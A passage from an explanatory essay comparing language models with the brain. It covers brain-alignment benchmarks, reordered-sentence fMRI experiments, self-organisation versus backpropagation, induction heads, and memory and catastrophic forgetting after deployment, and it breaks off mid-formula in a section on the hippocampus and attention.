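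Models also have nearly perfect access to earlier words. When a passage repeats, a model can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people do not speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Readers struggle with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, whereas models show only mild difficulty. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words brought its probabilities closer to human reading times. One study found otherwise, and Oh and Linzen say that the exact form of human forgetting is still unknown.

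Both the brain and the model may therefore predict words, but a large model predicts them in a way that people can't. As models grow, their predictions move away from human ones, but their activations tend to fit brain recordings better. This combination makes sense if larger models acquire more features that are useful for describing a text, but it is hard to explain if skill at prediction is what makes a model resemble a brain.

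### Stricter standards

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes four requirements that a model should meet before anyone says that it aligns with the brain:

- Its activations must predict recordings better than simple features do, and better than altered versions of themselves, for example the same vectors shifted in time so that they no longer line up with the words.
- Its fit must vary across brain sites in the way that one brain's match with another does.
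- Removing a particular component from its activations must reduce the fit at the sites where that component should matter.
- Its fit must come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

Jia applied the four requirements to three main datasets of electrical and magnetic recordings. None of the 146 combined comparisons met any of the requirements. An artificial signal that Jia planted in the data passed all four, so the tests could give positive results. In one dataset, activity from one recording session also matched activity from another in 744 of 864 comparisons of the kind the second requirement calls for.

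This is weaker evidence against language models than it appears. In the tests of prediction, only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and actual activity, even before Jia applied the controls, so the vectors had no predictive value in more than 90% of cases. Yet one of the three datasets comes from the nine podcast listeners in whom Goldstein's group found clear effects with GPT-2. Jia may have lost the signal when preparing the recordings or the vectors. Jia limits the conclusion to the data analysed. The case for stricter controls doesn't depend on this result, because Feghhi had already shown in a reanalysis how far a simple confound can raise a score.

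### A test with reordered sentences

Ordinary stories are a poor test of whether a model represents sentence structure as a brain does, because readers can infer most of what a story is about from its words without their order. Earlier studies found that shuffling the words of a text only modestly reduced the fit between models and brains. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) therefore wrote 108 sentences in six groups, with largely the same words within each group. One group started from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added, removed or replaced a part of the sentence. Others swapped the roles of the two people, as in "The director brought the equipment to the cameraman".

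Thirty people read all 108 sentences four times each in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which is more than twice as strong as the usual hospital scanner. They answered questions between the sentences to show that they were paying attention. Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis rather than an encoding model. For each of the 5,778 possible pairs of sentences, they calculated how similar the brain's two responses were and how similar a model's two representations were. They then measured whether the pairs most alike for the model were also most alike for the brain, after correcting for differences in sentence length. Of the 5,778 pairs, 918 were within a group.

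Fodor and colleagues compared four main ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averages the vectors of the sentence's words, so it gives the same result for both sentences about the cameraman and the director. The second uses a transformer's vector for the whole sentence. The third represents each sentence as a graph of who did what to whom and compares two sentences by counting the links their graphs share. The fourth, a hybrid, labels each word with its role, such as the one who brings or the one who receives, and builds a separate vector for each role. Swapping the cameraman and the director changes the vectors for two of the three roles.

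Every method correlated positively with brain activity over all 5,778 pairs, with only small differences between methods, but the methods differed more over the 918 pairs with similar words. The table gives each method's correlation with activity in the language areas, averaged across people. The last column gives its correlation with ratings of similarity of meaning by 502 other people, who each rated about 100 pairs.

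| Representation of the sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average result for five models) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of who did what to whom | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The negative number for averaged word vectors means that the pairs this method ranked as most alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. Transformers did better, but worse than both methods that represent roles explicitly, because they overestimated the similarity of sentences with swapped roles. The methods ranked in much the same order in every part of the language network.

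The brain correlations are all small, and they are hard to interpret because people's ratings of similarity had almost no correlation with the brain data on the same sentence pairs. If the brain data captured what the sentences meant to the readers, we would expect at least a modest correlation. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters saw two sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read one at a time.

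Vision is another possible source of error. In comments published with *When word order matters*, a reviewer noted that the match with the role-based methods was clearest in the visual cortex, and that it weakened elsewhere once the analysis controlled for visual cortex activity. The four methods still ranked in the same order after this control. The reviewer also noted that a transformer was the best single model over all the sentence pairs, where both words and structure vary.

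The experiment also doesn't show that transformers fail to represent who did what to whom. The hybrid method uses GPT-4, itself a transformer, to identify the roles, so a transformer can evidently work them out. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. The single vector that researchers took from a transformer to represent a whole sentence matched the brain poorly, and roles seem to have too little influence on that vector.

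### From a good fit to a shared mechanism

To get from "a model's activations predict brain activity" to "the brain works like the model", one has to accept four claims:

1. The activations predict recordings for new material.
2. They do so because model and brain represent the same features of language, beyond simple ones such as sentence length.
3. They share these features because both learned by predicting upcoming words.
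4. Two systems that learn the same features for the same purpose also compute them in the same way.

Many studies support the claim that a language model's activations predict new brain recordings, though often less accurately than early scores suggested. There is also reasonable evidence that models and brains share features. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that the match occurs only for models trained on human language and depends on the model having information about word order, so a complex network alone is not enough to produce it. The share of the match that remains after controlling for simple features varies between datasets.

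Brains and language models may share features because both learn by prediction, or only because complex learners develop similar features when they learn from the same natural material. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) calls this an open question. The results on surprisal and on the layers of language models favour the second explanation, although neither rules out the first.

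Even if the brain and a language model had the same objective, they might use different methods, as the transformers trained on planetary orbits showed. Tosato and colleagues recommended testing for a common algorithm by damaging comparable parts of both systems. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports damage only to models. Removing the core language components of six models weakened their fit to brain recordings from native speakers of English, Chinese and French, especially in the temporal and frontal language areas. This shows which parts of a model hold the features that fit the brain, but not that damage to a person's brain would have a comparable effect.

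Nastase and colleagues themselves write that a good linear fit does not, on its own, show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm, and they list differences in wiring, learning rule, objective and training material. They argue for a narrower claim about format, that both systems represent a word in its context as a pattern of activity across many units, with each unit responding to a mixture of features and no separation between grammar and meaning. One study they cite found that the context-dependent output of attention heads predicted brain activity much better than the grammatical links between words did.

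They conclude from this that if language models master language without built-in grammatical rules, the brain may not need them either. On their account, an English speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet were missing" relies on a very complex set of conventions learned from experience, not a compact rule about plural subjects.

Murphy (2026) defends the older view that syntax is algebraic. On this view, sentences follow formulas with slots, such as "X loves Y", so anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Murphy argues that an explicit account of this algebra limits which neural mechanisms could produce language, and that researchers should look for mechanisms that fit it. He calls the programme speculative and open to revision.

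The evidence on format cannot settle this dispute. Neural population codes also occur in vision and the control of movement, as Nastase and colleagues acknowledge, so finding one in language areas reveals little about the computation there. A distributed format can also represent structured relations. Feng and Steinhardt found that language models use matching tags to link people to their cities. These tags work much like the slots of a formula, even though no single unit represents a slot.

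The experiment with reordered sentences partly supports both sides. Representing roles explicitly improved the match with the brain, as expected if the brain tracks who fills which role. But methods that represented only grammatical form did poorly, which fits the view that the brain processes grammar and meaning together.

### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding model can miss a large mismatch between a network and the brain, because the regression can give zero weight to activations that don't improve its predictions. Suppose a network represents shape and texture in separate units, and a brain area represents only shape. The network's units would predict the brain area's activity perfectly, but that activity could predict only the network's shape units.

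To test for such a mismatch in vision, Kohitij Kar and Sabine Muzellec recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area important for recognising objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the monkeys and several image-recognition networks processed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or artworks. The researchers first predicted the neurons' activity from the networks' units, as is usual, then predicted the units' activity from the neurons.

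Muzellec and Kar (2025) report in *Reverse Predictivity* that the best networks explained about 50% of the variance in monkey neurons' responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the units in those same networks. Recording too few neurons does not fully explain this, since one monkey's neurons predicted another's about equally well in both directions. The units that the neurons could predict were also those most closely related to how the monkeys and people behaved when recognising objects.

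Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks partly rely on features that the brain does not use. This conclusion may be too strong, because they recorded from one area, and cells elsewhere in the brain might match some of the remaining units. The result also concerns vision networks rather than transformers trained on text, but encoding models of language have the same weakness. A language model trained on far more text than anyone could read very probably has many features that no listener's brain shares, and a score based only on predicting brain activity from the model would not reveal them.

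## Self-organisation and training by a global error signal

A brain and a language model may represent some of the same features of language but acquire them in different ways. During training, a program calculates an error at the language model's output and uses it to adjust every weight. Much of a brain's structure instead comes from cells responding to their neighbours. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, among others, thinks this difference helps explain why brains learn much more efficiently.

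### What counts as self-organisation

*The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling* quotes a 2001 definition by Scott Camazine and colleagues, in which self-organisation is a process where a system's overall pattern comes solely from interactions among its parts. The parts follow rules using only local information, without reference to the overall pattern. For example, each starling in a flock adjusts its flight to a few nearby birds, and no bird has a plan of the flock's shape. A marching band can be just as orderly, but it is not self-organised because its players follow a chart that someone drew.

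Emergence is a wider term that covers any property a whole has but its parts lack. The pressure of a gas in a bottle is emergent because no single molecule has a pressure, but the gas isn't organised. Learning is a lasting change that results from experience, and it can occur with or without self-organisation. A spam filter, for example, learns because a central program adjusts its settings. Self-organisation can also occur without learning, as when a snowflake forms.

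People often use these terms loosely. The introduction to "The Emergent Mind", an episode of the podcast *From Our Neurons to Yours*, describes patterns of activity in neural networks that "self-organize" through experience instead of following explicit rules. Camazine's definition also requires that the parts not depend on a signal about the whole.

### How a brain wires itself

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold about 6 billion bits. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. Listing the target of every synapse would therefore take about 250,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold, even at the low estimate of 43 trillion synapses. So genes must mostly specify rules for growth instead of individual connections. The neurobiologist Robin Hiesinger argues on Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* that current AI leaves out this growth,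 which he considers an essential part of what makes brains intelligent.

Some of the rules leave little room for experience. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back, but the frogs then aimed low at flies above them and never learned to correct the mistake. The fibres had returned to their original targets even though those connections were now useless. Researchers later identified chemicals whose concentration varies gradually across the retina and the areas it connects to. A growing fibre can find roughly the right place by responding to the concentrations around its tip.

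Activity then begins to refine this rough map before the animal can see. In 1991 Markus Meister and colleagues recorded waves of spontaneous firing that spread across the immature retinas of cats and ferrets. Neighbouring cells fire together in a wave, so the timing of their firing indicates which cells are neighbours, and Hebbian strengthening of synapses can refine the map accordingly. The two eyes produce their waves independently, which could also help the brain separate their inputs. When Anna Penn, Carla Shatz and colleagues blocked the waves in newborn ferrets in 1998, the inputs from the two eyes failed to separate normally in the thalamus.

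Researchers have disagreed about whether the pattern of the waves matters or only the presence of activity. In 2003 Andrew Huberman and colleagues disrupted the coordinated firing in ferrets, and the inputs still separated. But in 2011 Hong-ping Xu and colleagues found that the inputs did not separate properly in mice whose waves covered smaller areas but whose overall activity was near normal. This suggests that the pattern matters at least in part.

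Hebbian learning is unstable by itself. Stronger synapses make a cell fire more, and more firing strengthens the synapses again. Homeostatic scaling counteracts this by adjusting all of a cell's synapses together. A simple version is

wᵢ ← wᵢ [1 + η(r₀ − r)]

where wᵢ is the strength of synapse i, r is the cell's recent firing rate, r₀ is the rate it returns to, and η sets the size of the change. If the cell fires 10 times a second, r₀ is 5 and η is 0.1, every strength halves. Synapses of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.5, 1 and 2, so the cell becomes quieter but keeps the relative strengths it has learned.

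Gina Turrigiano and colleagues found this kind of scaling in cultured rat neurons in 1998. When they blocked inhibition, the cells fired much more at first but returned almost to their usual rate within two days. Each cell adjusts using only its own activity, yet the whole network's activity stays within a workable range.

### Backpropagation

Developers train transformers by backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight contributed to the error at the output. For example, a network might have an input of 1, one middle unit and one output. If the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, the middle unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the output should have been 2, the error is 1 − 2 = −1.

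The program calculates the second weight's share of the error by multiplying the error by the activity that reached that weight, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. For the first weight, it carries the error back through the second weight and multiplies by the input of 1, so the share is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its share. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises to about 1.44.

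In a larger network, the error signal for unit i and the change in the weight it receives from unit k are

δᵢ = f′(aᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ

Δwᵢₖ = −η δᵢ xₖ

where the sum runs over the units j that unit i feeds into, f′(aᵢ) is the slope of unit i's response at its current input, and xₖ is unit k's activity. In a language model, the calculation starts with the probability the model gave to each token, minus 1 for the token that really came next. It then works back through every layer to the embeddings.

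The second formula alone closely resembles a local learning rule, since it multiplies a signal at the receiving unit by the activity of the sending unit. Backpropagation is global because δᵢ depends on the final error and on every weight along the paths from the receiving unit to the output.

### Whether neurons could do it

Francis Crick argued in 1989 that brains were unlikely to use backpropagation, and many neuroscientists still agree. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) starts from the premise that backpropagation is biologically implausible. There are three main objections to the idea that brains use it.

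- To change the first weight in the example, the program needed the value of the second. A synapse carries signals one way, so a brain would need separate backward connections whose strengths matched the forward ones and kept matching them as both changed.
- Backpropagation has separate phases. The network first produces an output and then sends errors back without altering the activity that produced it. A brain receives new input all the time, and its feedback does affect ongoing activity.
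- Each weight change uses the activity from the forward phase, so every cell would have to store that activity until the error arrived. In training a transformer, the software stores or recalculates these values for every layer and token.

A brain could avoid all three by broadcasting one reward signal, perhaps through dopamine, and strengthening whichever synapses had just been active. But if a million cells receive the same signal, it carries almost no information about what any one of them should have done differently. Each synapse would have to average over many attempts, and learning would slow down as the network grew.

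The matching problem is less serious than it looked, because in 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn with fixed, random backward connections. Suppose the backward connection in the example has a strength of −1 instead of 2. The first weight then falls, which makes the output worse for a while. Once that weight is negative, the middle unit's activity is negative too, and the second weight also starts to fall. With small enough steps, the weights settle at about −2.43 and −0.82, which give the correct output of 2. The second weight now has the same sign as the backward connection, so the errors sent back through that connection change the first weight in the right direction.

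But in 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several relatives did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation by using a local rule to align the backward connections with the forward ones.

*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap et al., 2020) reviews the wider problem and proposes that feedback moves the activity of cells in earlier layers towards values that would have produced a better output. The difference between a cell's activity with and without this feedback can replace δᵢ, so no cell has to transmit a separate error. Each cell must still keep feedback and feedforward signals apart, which it might do by receiving feedback at the tips of its dendrites and feedforward signals at the base.

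*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that the brain may learn by a better method than backpropagation. In this method, called prospective configuration, the network's activity first settles into the pattern it should produce after learning, and the weights then change to preserve that pattern. Predictive coding networks work this way.

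Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but still smells the salmon. In a simple network for this example, one middle unit links the sight to both expectations, and all three connections have a weight of 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight to the middle unit. Both expectations depend on that connection, so the bear also expects the smell of salmon less strongly next time.

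Under prospective configuration, the middle unit first settles at 2/3, the average of the values implied by the river (1), the silence (0) and the smell (1). The connection to the smell must now turn 2/3 into 1, so it grows stronger and partly makes up for the weakened shared connection. If both methods reduce the expected sound to 0.64, the expected smell falls to 0.80 with backpropagation but only to 0.92 with prospective configuration.

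In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation from few examples and in changing conditions, and that it reproduced several results from experiments on people and animals. However, their networks were small, and on an ordinary computer a network takes many steps to settle for each example.

Evidence from living brains is only beginning to appear. In 2023 Valerio Francioni and colleagues trained mice to control a signal with a few chosen neurons, some of which had to fire more and others less. Signals in the outer dendrites differed between the two groups, as expected if each neuron receives its own error rather than a single reward signal broadcast to all of them. The three objections are good reasons to think that brains do not run textbook backpropagation, but much weaker reasons to think that a neuron gets no information about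 how it contributed to a distant error.

### Growing from the inside

Bach described the contrast in an interview before the release of GPT-4, roughly transcribed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*. In his view, engineers work from the outside in. They start in a workshop with parts they understand, decide what functions they want, and constrain the material so that it does nothing else. Nature works from the inside out, as when a seed grows into a tree by bringing the matter around it under control.

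Bach suspects that the genome likewise contains no detailed plan of the mind, only enough information to start one growing. Different ways of organising the brain then compete until one wins. He sees support for this in children who lose much of their brain and still grow up able to live normally. In his account, a neuron resembles a small animal that must be useful to its neighbours to survive.

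*AGI & Consciousness* summarises a talk in which Bach applied the contrast to language models. Developers choose a model's architecture, data and objective, whereas a brain has to work out which data matter and what structure to impose on them. Bach thinks this is why language models need so much data and energy.

Bach's argument combines who sets the goals and chooses the data with how the parts coordinate their changes, but these can vary independently. A game-playing program can generate its own training games and still learn by backpropagation. In Scardecchia's network, every connection follows a local rule, but a person supplies the correct answers. Evidence that brains learn locally is therefore not evidence that a system must set its own goals to learn.

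Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, make a similar case from biology. They object that engineers supply an AI system's data and goals, and that the same fixed rules usually govern all its parts. Living things are made of parts that solve problems themselves. In newts, for example, eight to ten cells usually form the wall of a kidney tubule. When researchers enlarged the cells, fewer cells formed a tubule of the same size, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the channel. Tadpoles with an eye on the tail can learn from what they see with it, even though its nerve runs to the spinal cord rather than the brain.

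These examples are good evidence that a body can reach the same result by different means, with no fixed instructions for each part. They do not fit Camazine's definition neatly, because Pezzulo and Levin think that the collective stores a target shape, partly in patterns of voltage across its tissues, and that this target directs the cells. They also do not rule out similar flexibility in a network trained by a global error. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer in a language model and found that a later layer often compensated, though nobody had trained the model to cope with such damage.

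Independent parts also carry a risk. Pezzulo and Levin describe cancer as cells returning to their own goals and no longer pursuing the body's, and they note that engineers avoid this problem by giving parts very little autonomy. They also acknowledge that AI developers are making more use of self-play and of methods in which a system seeks out its own training data.

### Circuits that nobody specified

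Transformers are a difficult case for Bach's contrast because developers do not design most of what a trained model contains. The best-studied example of an undesigned structure is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues traced it through the training of 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later returns to "Ada". An attention head in an early layer has already stored, at the position of "Quill", the information that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position carrying that information and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token. The pair of heads can do this for any two tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training, so it doesn't rely on memorised phrases. A model with only one layer can't form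 this circuit, because the second head uses the first head's output.

Induction heads appear abruptly early in training, when the loss curve shows a bump. At the same point, models become much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models took away much of their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability is only correlational.

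Later work examined why the change is sudden. Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held selected activations fixed throughout training, a method inspired by experiments that switch neurons on and off with light. They found three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

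An induction head meets half of Camazine's definition of self-organisation. No developer specified it, and the loss rewards good predictions without favouring any particular circuit. But every weight change that built it used an error from the model's output, so the process was not local. The induction head is therefore emergent and learned, but not self-organised in the strict sense. *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (Vieira and Gabora, 2026) suggests that self-organisation may instead occur briefly while a trained model uses its context, and that it does not persist from one context to the next, though this is still a hypothesis.

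Bach acknowledged this problem in the same interview, saying that GPT-3 had already begun to depart from outside-in design because nobody entered its knowledge by hand and a fairly simple algorithm found the structure in its data. On the podcast Manifold in 2024, he said he still expected human-level AI to need an algorithm other than the transformer, but that there was no proof that transformers were insufficient.

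The brain does not fit the contrast perfectly either. Sperry's frogs kept their inherited wiring even when it caused errors. Growth follows local rules, but natural selection shaped those rules according to whether whole animals reproduced, which is as global a signal as a training loss.

### Self-organising machines

Training on a global error can also produce a self-organising system. For *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues built a grid of cells that all run the same small network of about 8,000 weights. Each cell responds only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Starting from a single cell, the grid grows into a picture of a lizard, and some versions regrow parts that the researchers erase. The researchers trained the network by comparing the whole finished picture with the target and backpropagating the error through every step of growth,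 so backpropagation played roughly the role that evolution played for the newt.

Systems that also learn by local rules have remained small or have handled only simple tasks. Scardecchia's network learned to classify a harder version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without calculating or approximating gradients, but he leaves larger problems to future work. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple classification tasks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveyed a wide range of neural networks and found that the largest still learn by backpropagation or methods close to it. Many spiking networks also learn this way, even though they copy the brain's signals.

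The comparison is somewhat unfair to local rules because, as Al Mubasher and Awad point out, today's chips are built for the large, dense multiplications that backpropagation uses and handle scattered local updates poorly. Local learning might do better on other hardware, but no result at the scale of a modern language model yet shows this.

In the interview *AGI & Consciousness*, Bach proposes a more direct test. He would build artificial cells and give them increasingly difficult sequences to predict, such as the frames of a video. Researchers would then look for rules that make the cells organise themselves, and for a sudden jump in what they can do. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) outlines a related programme at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. Fitz wants to study how groups of communicating learners form a shared model of themselves. His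 main interest is consciousness, but a group that learned to predict well through local communication alone would also be evidence for Bach's claim about learning, particularly if it needed much less data than a transformer of similar ability.

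## Learning after training: fixed weights and changing synapses

Backpropagation normally stops before anyone uses a language model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, a model's weights stay the same however many conversations it has, and new information affects its output only through the context window. A brain's synapses, by contrast, keep changing while the brain uses them.

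Developers choose to freeze a transformer's weights when they deploy it, but they could keep training the model on each day's conversations. The main obstacle is that new training tends to damage what the model learned earlier.

### A name learned on Monday

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that the new accountant's name is Ottilie. Each layer computes keys and values for these tokens, and the software stores them. If the user asks 20 minutes later who handles expenses, the model can answer because attention can draw on the stored keys and values. On Friday the user opens a new conversation, and the model runs with the same weights it had on Monday, which contain nothing about Ottilie.

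The chatbot can still produce the name if its software has carried it over. It may insert a saved note, such as "new accountant: Ottilie", into every later conversation, or search old conversations for relevant passages. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* points out that such notes do the same job as the summaries a model writes when its context window fills up. In both, the model compresses information for a later run of itself. A later conversation starts without any detail the note leaves out, such as that Ottilie is away on Thursdays.

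When a person meets Ottilie, synapses begin to change within seconds in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for remembering events. Ordinary Hebbian learning can't easily explain how someone remembers a name after hearing it once. According to The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking*, a lasting change in slices of cortex requires 50 or more closely timed pairings of spikes, and the effect of fewer pairings fades over minutes or hours. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes another mechanism, which Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues studied in mice in 2017. A single long voltage signal in a hippocampal cell's dendrites strengthened synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it.

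By Friday the person has slept four times, and the hippocampus has probably reactivated parts of the memory during sleep. Seeing the face again activates some of the cells that were active on Monday, and their strengthened connections can reactivate the rest. People often forget names anyway, so a chatbot with a good note has an advantage in recalling them. But the meeting also changed other connections without anyone deciding what to record, so the person may recognise Ottilie's voice on the telephone. Rao and colleagues list episodic memory, the memory of particular events, as one of three main things that brains have and current models lack.

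### In-context learning

In-context learning changes a model's responses based on material in its context window, without changing its weights. For example, a model given the meanings of three invented words can use those words in its next sentence. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as the only adaptable part of a deployed language model.

In simple cases, in-context learning can do exactly what a weight change would do. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention step without the softmax can reproduce one step of gradient descent, the method that training uses to lower the loss. Suppose a program multiplies its input by one weight, which starts at 0, and has two examples, in which the inputs 1 and 2 have the answers 2 and 4. With a step size of 0.2, the weight becomes 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the program's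 answer for 3 is 6. Attention can get the same answer without changing a weight. If the example inputs are the keys, their answers are the values and 3 is the query, the output is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6. Researchers dispute whether large language models do anything like this.

In-context learning also works on a much larger scale. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Models can even use a fact more flexibly when it is in the context than when they learned it in training. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B, but could when the sentence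 was in the context.

But what a model learns in context lasts only while the software keeps supplying the text. The computation needed for each new token also grows in proportion to the length of the context, because full attention goes through the keys and values of every earlier token, as Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) note in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Long contexts can also be unreliable. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes failures in which the relevant evidence is in the context but has too little effect on the next token.

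Behrouz and colleagues compare a deployed model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953. The comparison overstates the model's ability to learn, because Molaison could still pick up a new skill. Over three days, he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice from one conversation to the next.

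### Why new learning can destroy old

One way to make a fact last without notes is to train the model on it. But in *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) warn that repeatedly updating a model with new data often leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes the model worse at old ones.

A single unit with two inputs shows why new training can undo earlier learning. Suppose both weights are 1 and the unit has learned to output 2 when both inputs are on. It is then trained to output 0 when only the first input is on. The first weight falls to 0, and the second doesn't change because its input was off. The unit now outputs 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong. Weights of 0 and 2 would be right in both cases, and training that alternates between the two examples would find them. The unit had enough capacity for both outputs, but the new training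 left out the old example.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a network that had learned to add 1 to other digits. When they trained it to add 2, it soon lost the ability to add 1.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids such losses by having two learning systems. In their complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and stores each experience as a sparse pattern that overlaps little with others, so learning Ottilie's name hardly disturbs the memory of another colleague's name. The cortex learns slowly and stores what many experiences have in common. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, and the cortex learns from them a little at a time, mixed with older material. The mixing has the same effect as alternating between the unit's two examples.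 In Regan and colleagues' summary, the theory's central claim is that no single store could both take in new experiences quickly and keep accumulated knowledge stable.

The evidence for replay is good. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the short bursts of hippocampal activity in which much replay occurs, and the rats did worse on a test of spatial memory.

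The division between a fast hippocampus and a slow cortex is less strict than the theory first suggested. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where to find each flavour of food. The rats could then learn new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and they still remembered these pairs after the researchers damaged the hippocampus 48 hours later. New information may enter the cortex quickly if it fits what the animal already knows. A name is more arbitrary, so it probably depends on the hippocampus for longer.

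A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained image networks to distinguish one pair of ImageNet categories after another. They tested each network only on its current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't lower its score. Accuracy was as high as 89% on early pairs but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Regularly resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values prevented the decline. The networks were small, and the result doesn't show whether or how quickly a large language model would decline.

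### Separate branches for separate memories

The brain may also protect old memories within single neurons. Many neuroscientists think a memory depends on an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that become active together. If the assemblies for Ottilie and another colleague share some cells, strengthening one assembly could disrupt the other.

*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Onasch, Miehl and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) proposes a solution based on dendrites. In its simulated network of spiking neurons, each excitatory cell has several dendritic branches. Context-dependent inhibition determines which branches can change their synapses and protects the others. A neuron can therefore join one assembly through one branch and a second through another.

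The simulated network could recall a whole assembly from part of its input and combine assemblies across several brain areas, according to *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster to which one of the modellers belongs. In one test, the network received sounds along with pictures that it could not tell apart by sight alone, and assemblies in a later area separated the pictures correctly.

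The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) calls the mechanism realistic but says it still needs experimental confirmation. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* (Wilmes and Clopath, 2023) had already proposed that dendrites allow learning in one part of a neuron at a time. Some animal experiments make this plausible. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports that dendrites in the hippocampus can act independently of the rest of the cell. Emily Caldwell of Ohio State News describes a mouse study in which forming one memory prepared certain dendrites to store others over the next few hours.

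Neither experiment tested whether inhibition protects old memories. The proposal also requires inhibition to select a suitable branch for each context, and a neuron has a limited number of branches.

### Attention and the hippocampus

The hippocampus has a surprisingly direct mathematical link to transformers. James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens described it in a paper first released in 2021. They began with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. As the model moves around a simulated environment, it updates a code for its position. At each place, it links that code with what it finds there, using the same kind of Hebbian rule as the network of neurons and astrocytes that Kozachkov and colleagues proposed. The place codes serve as keys and what was there as values. In simplified form, a query q retrieves

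Σ v (k · q)

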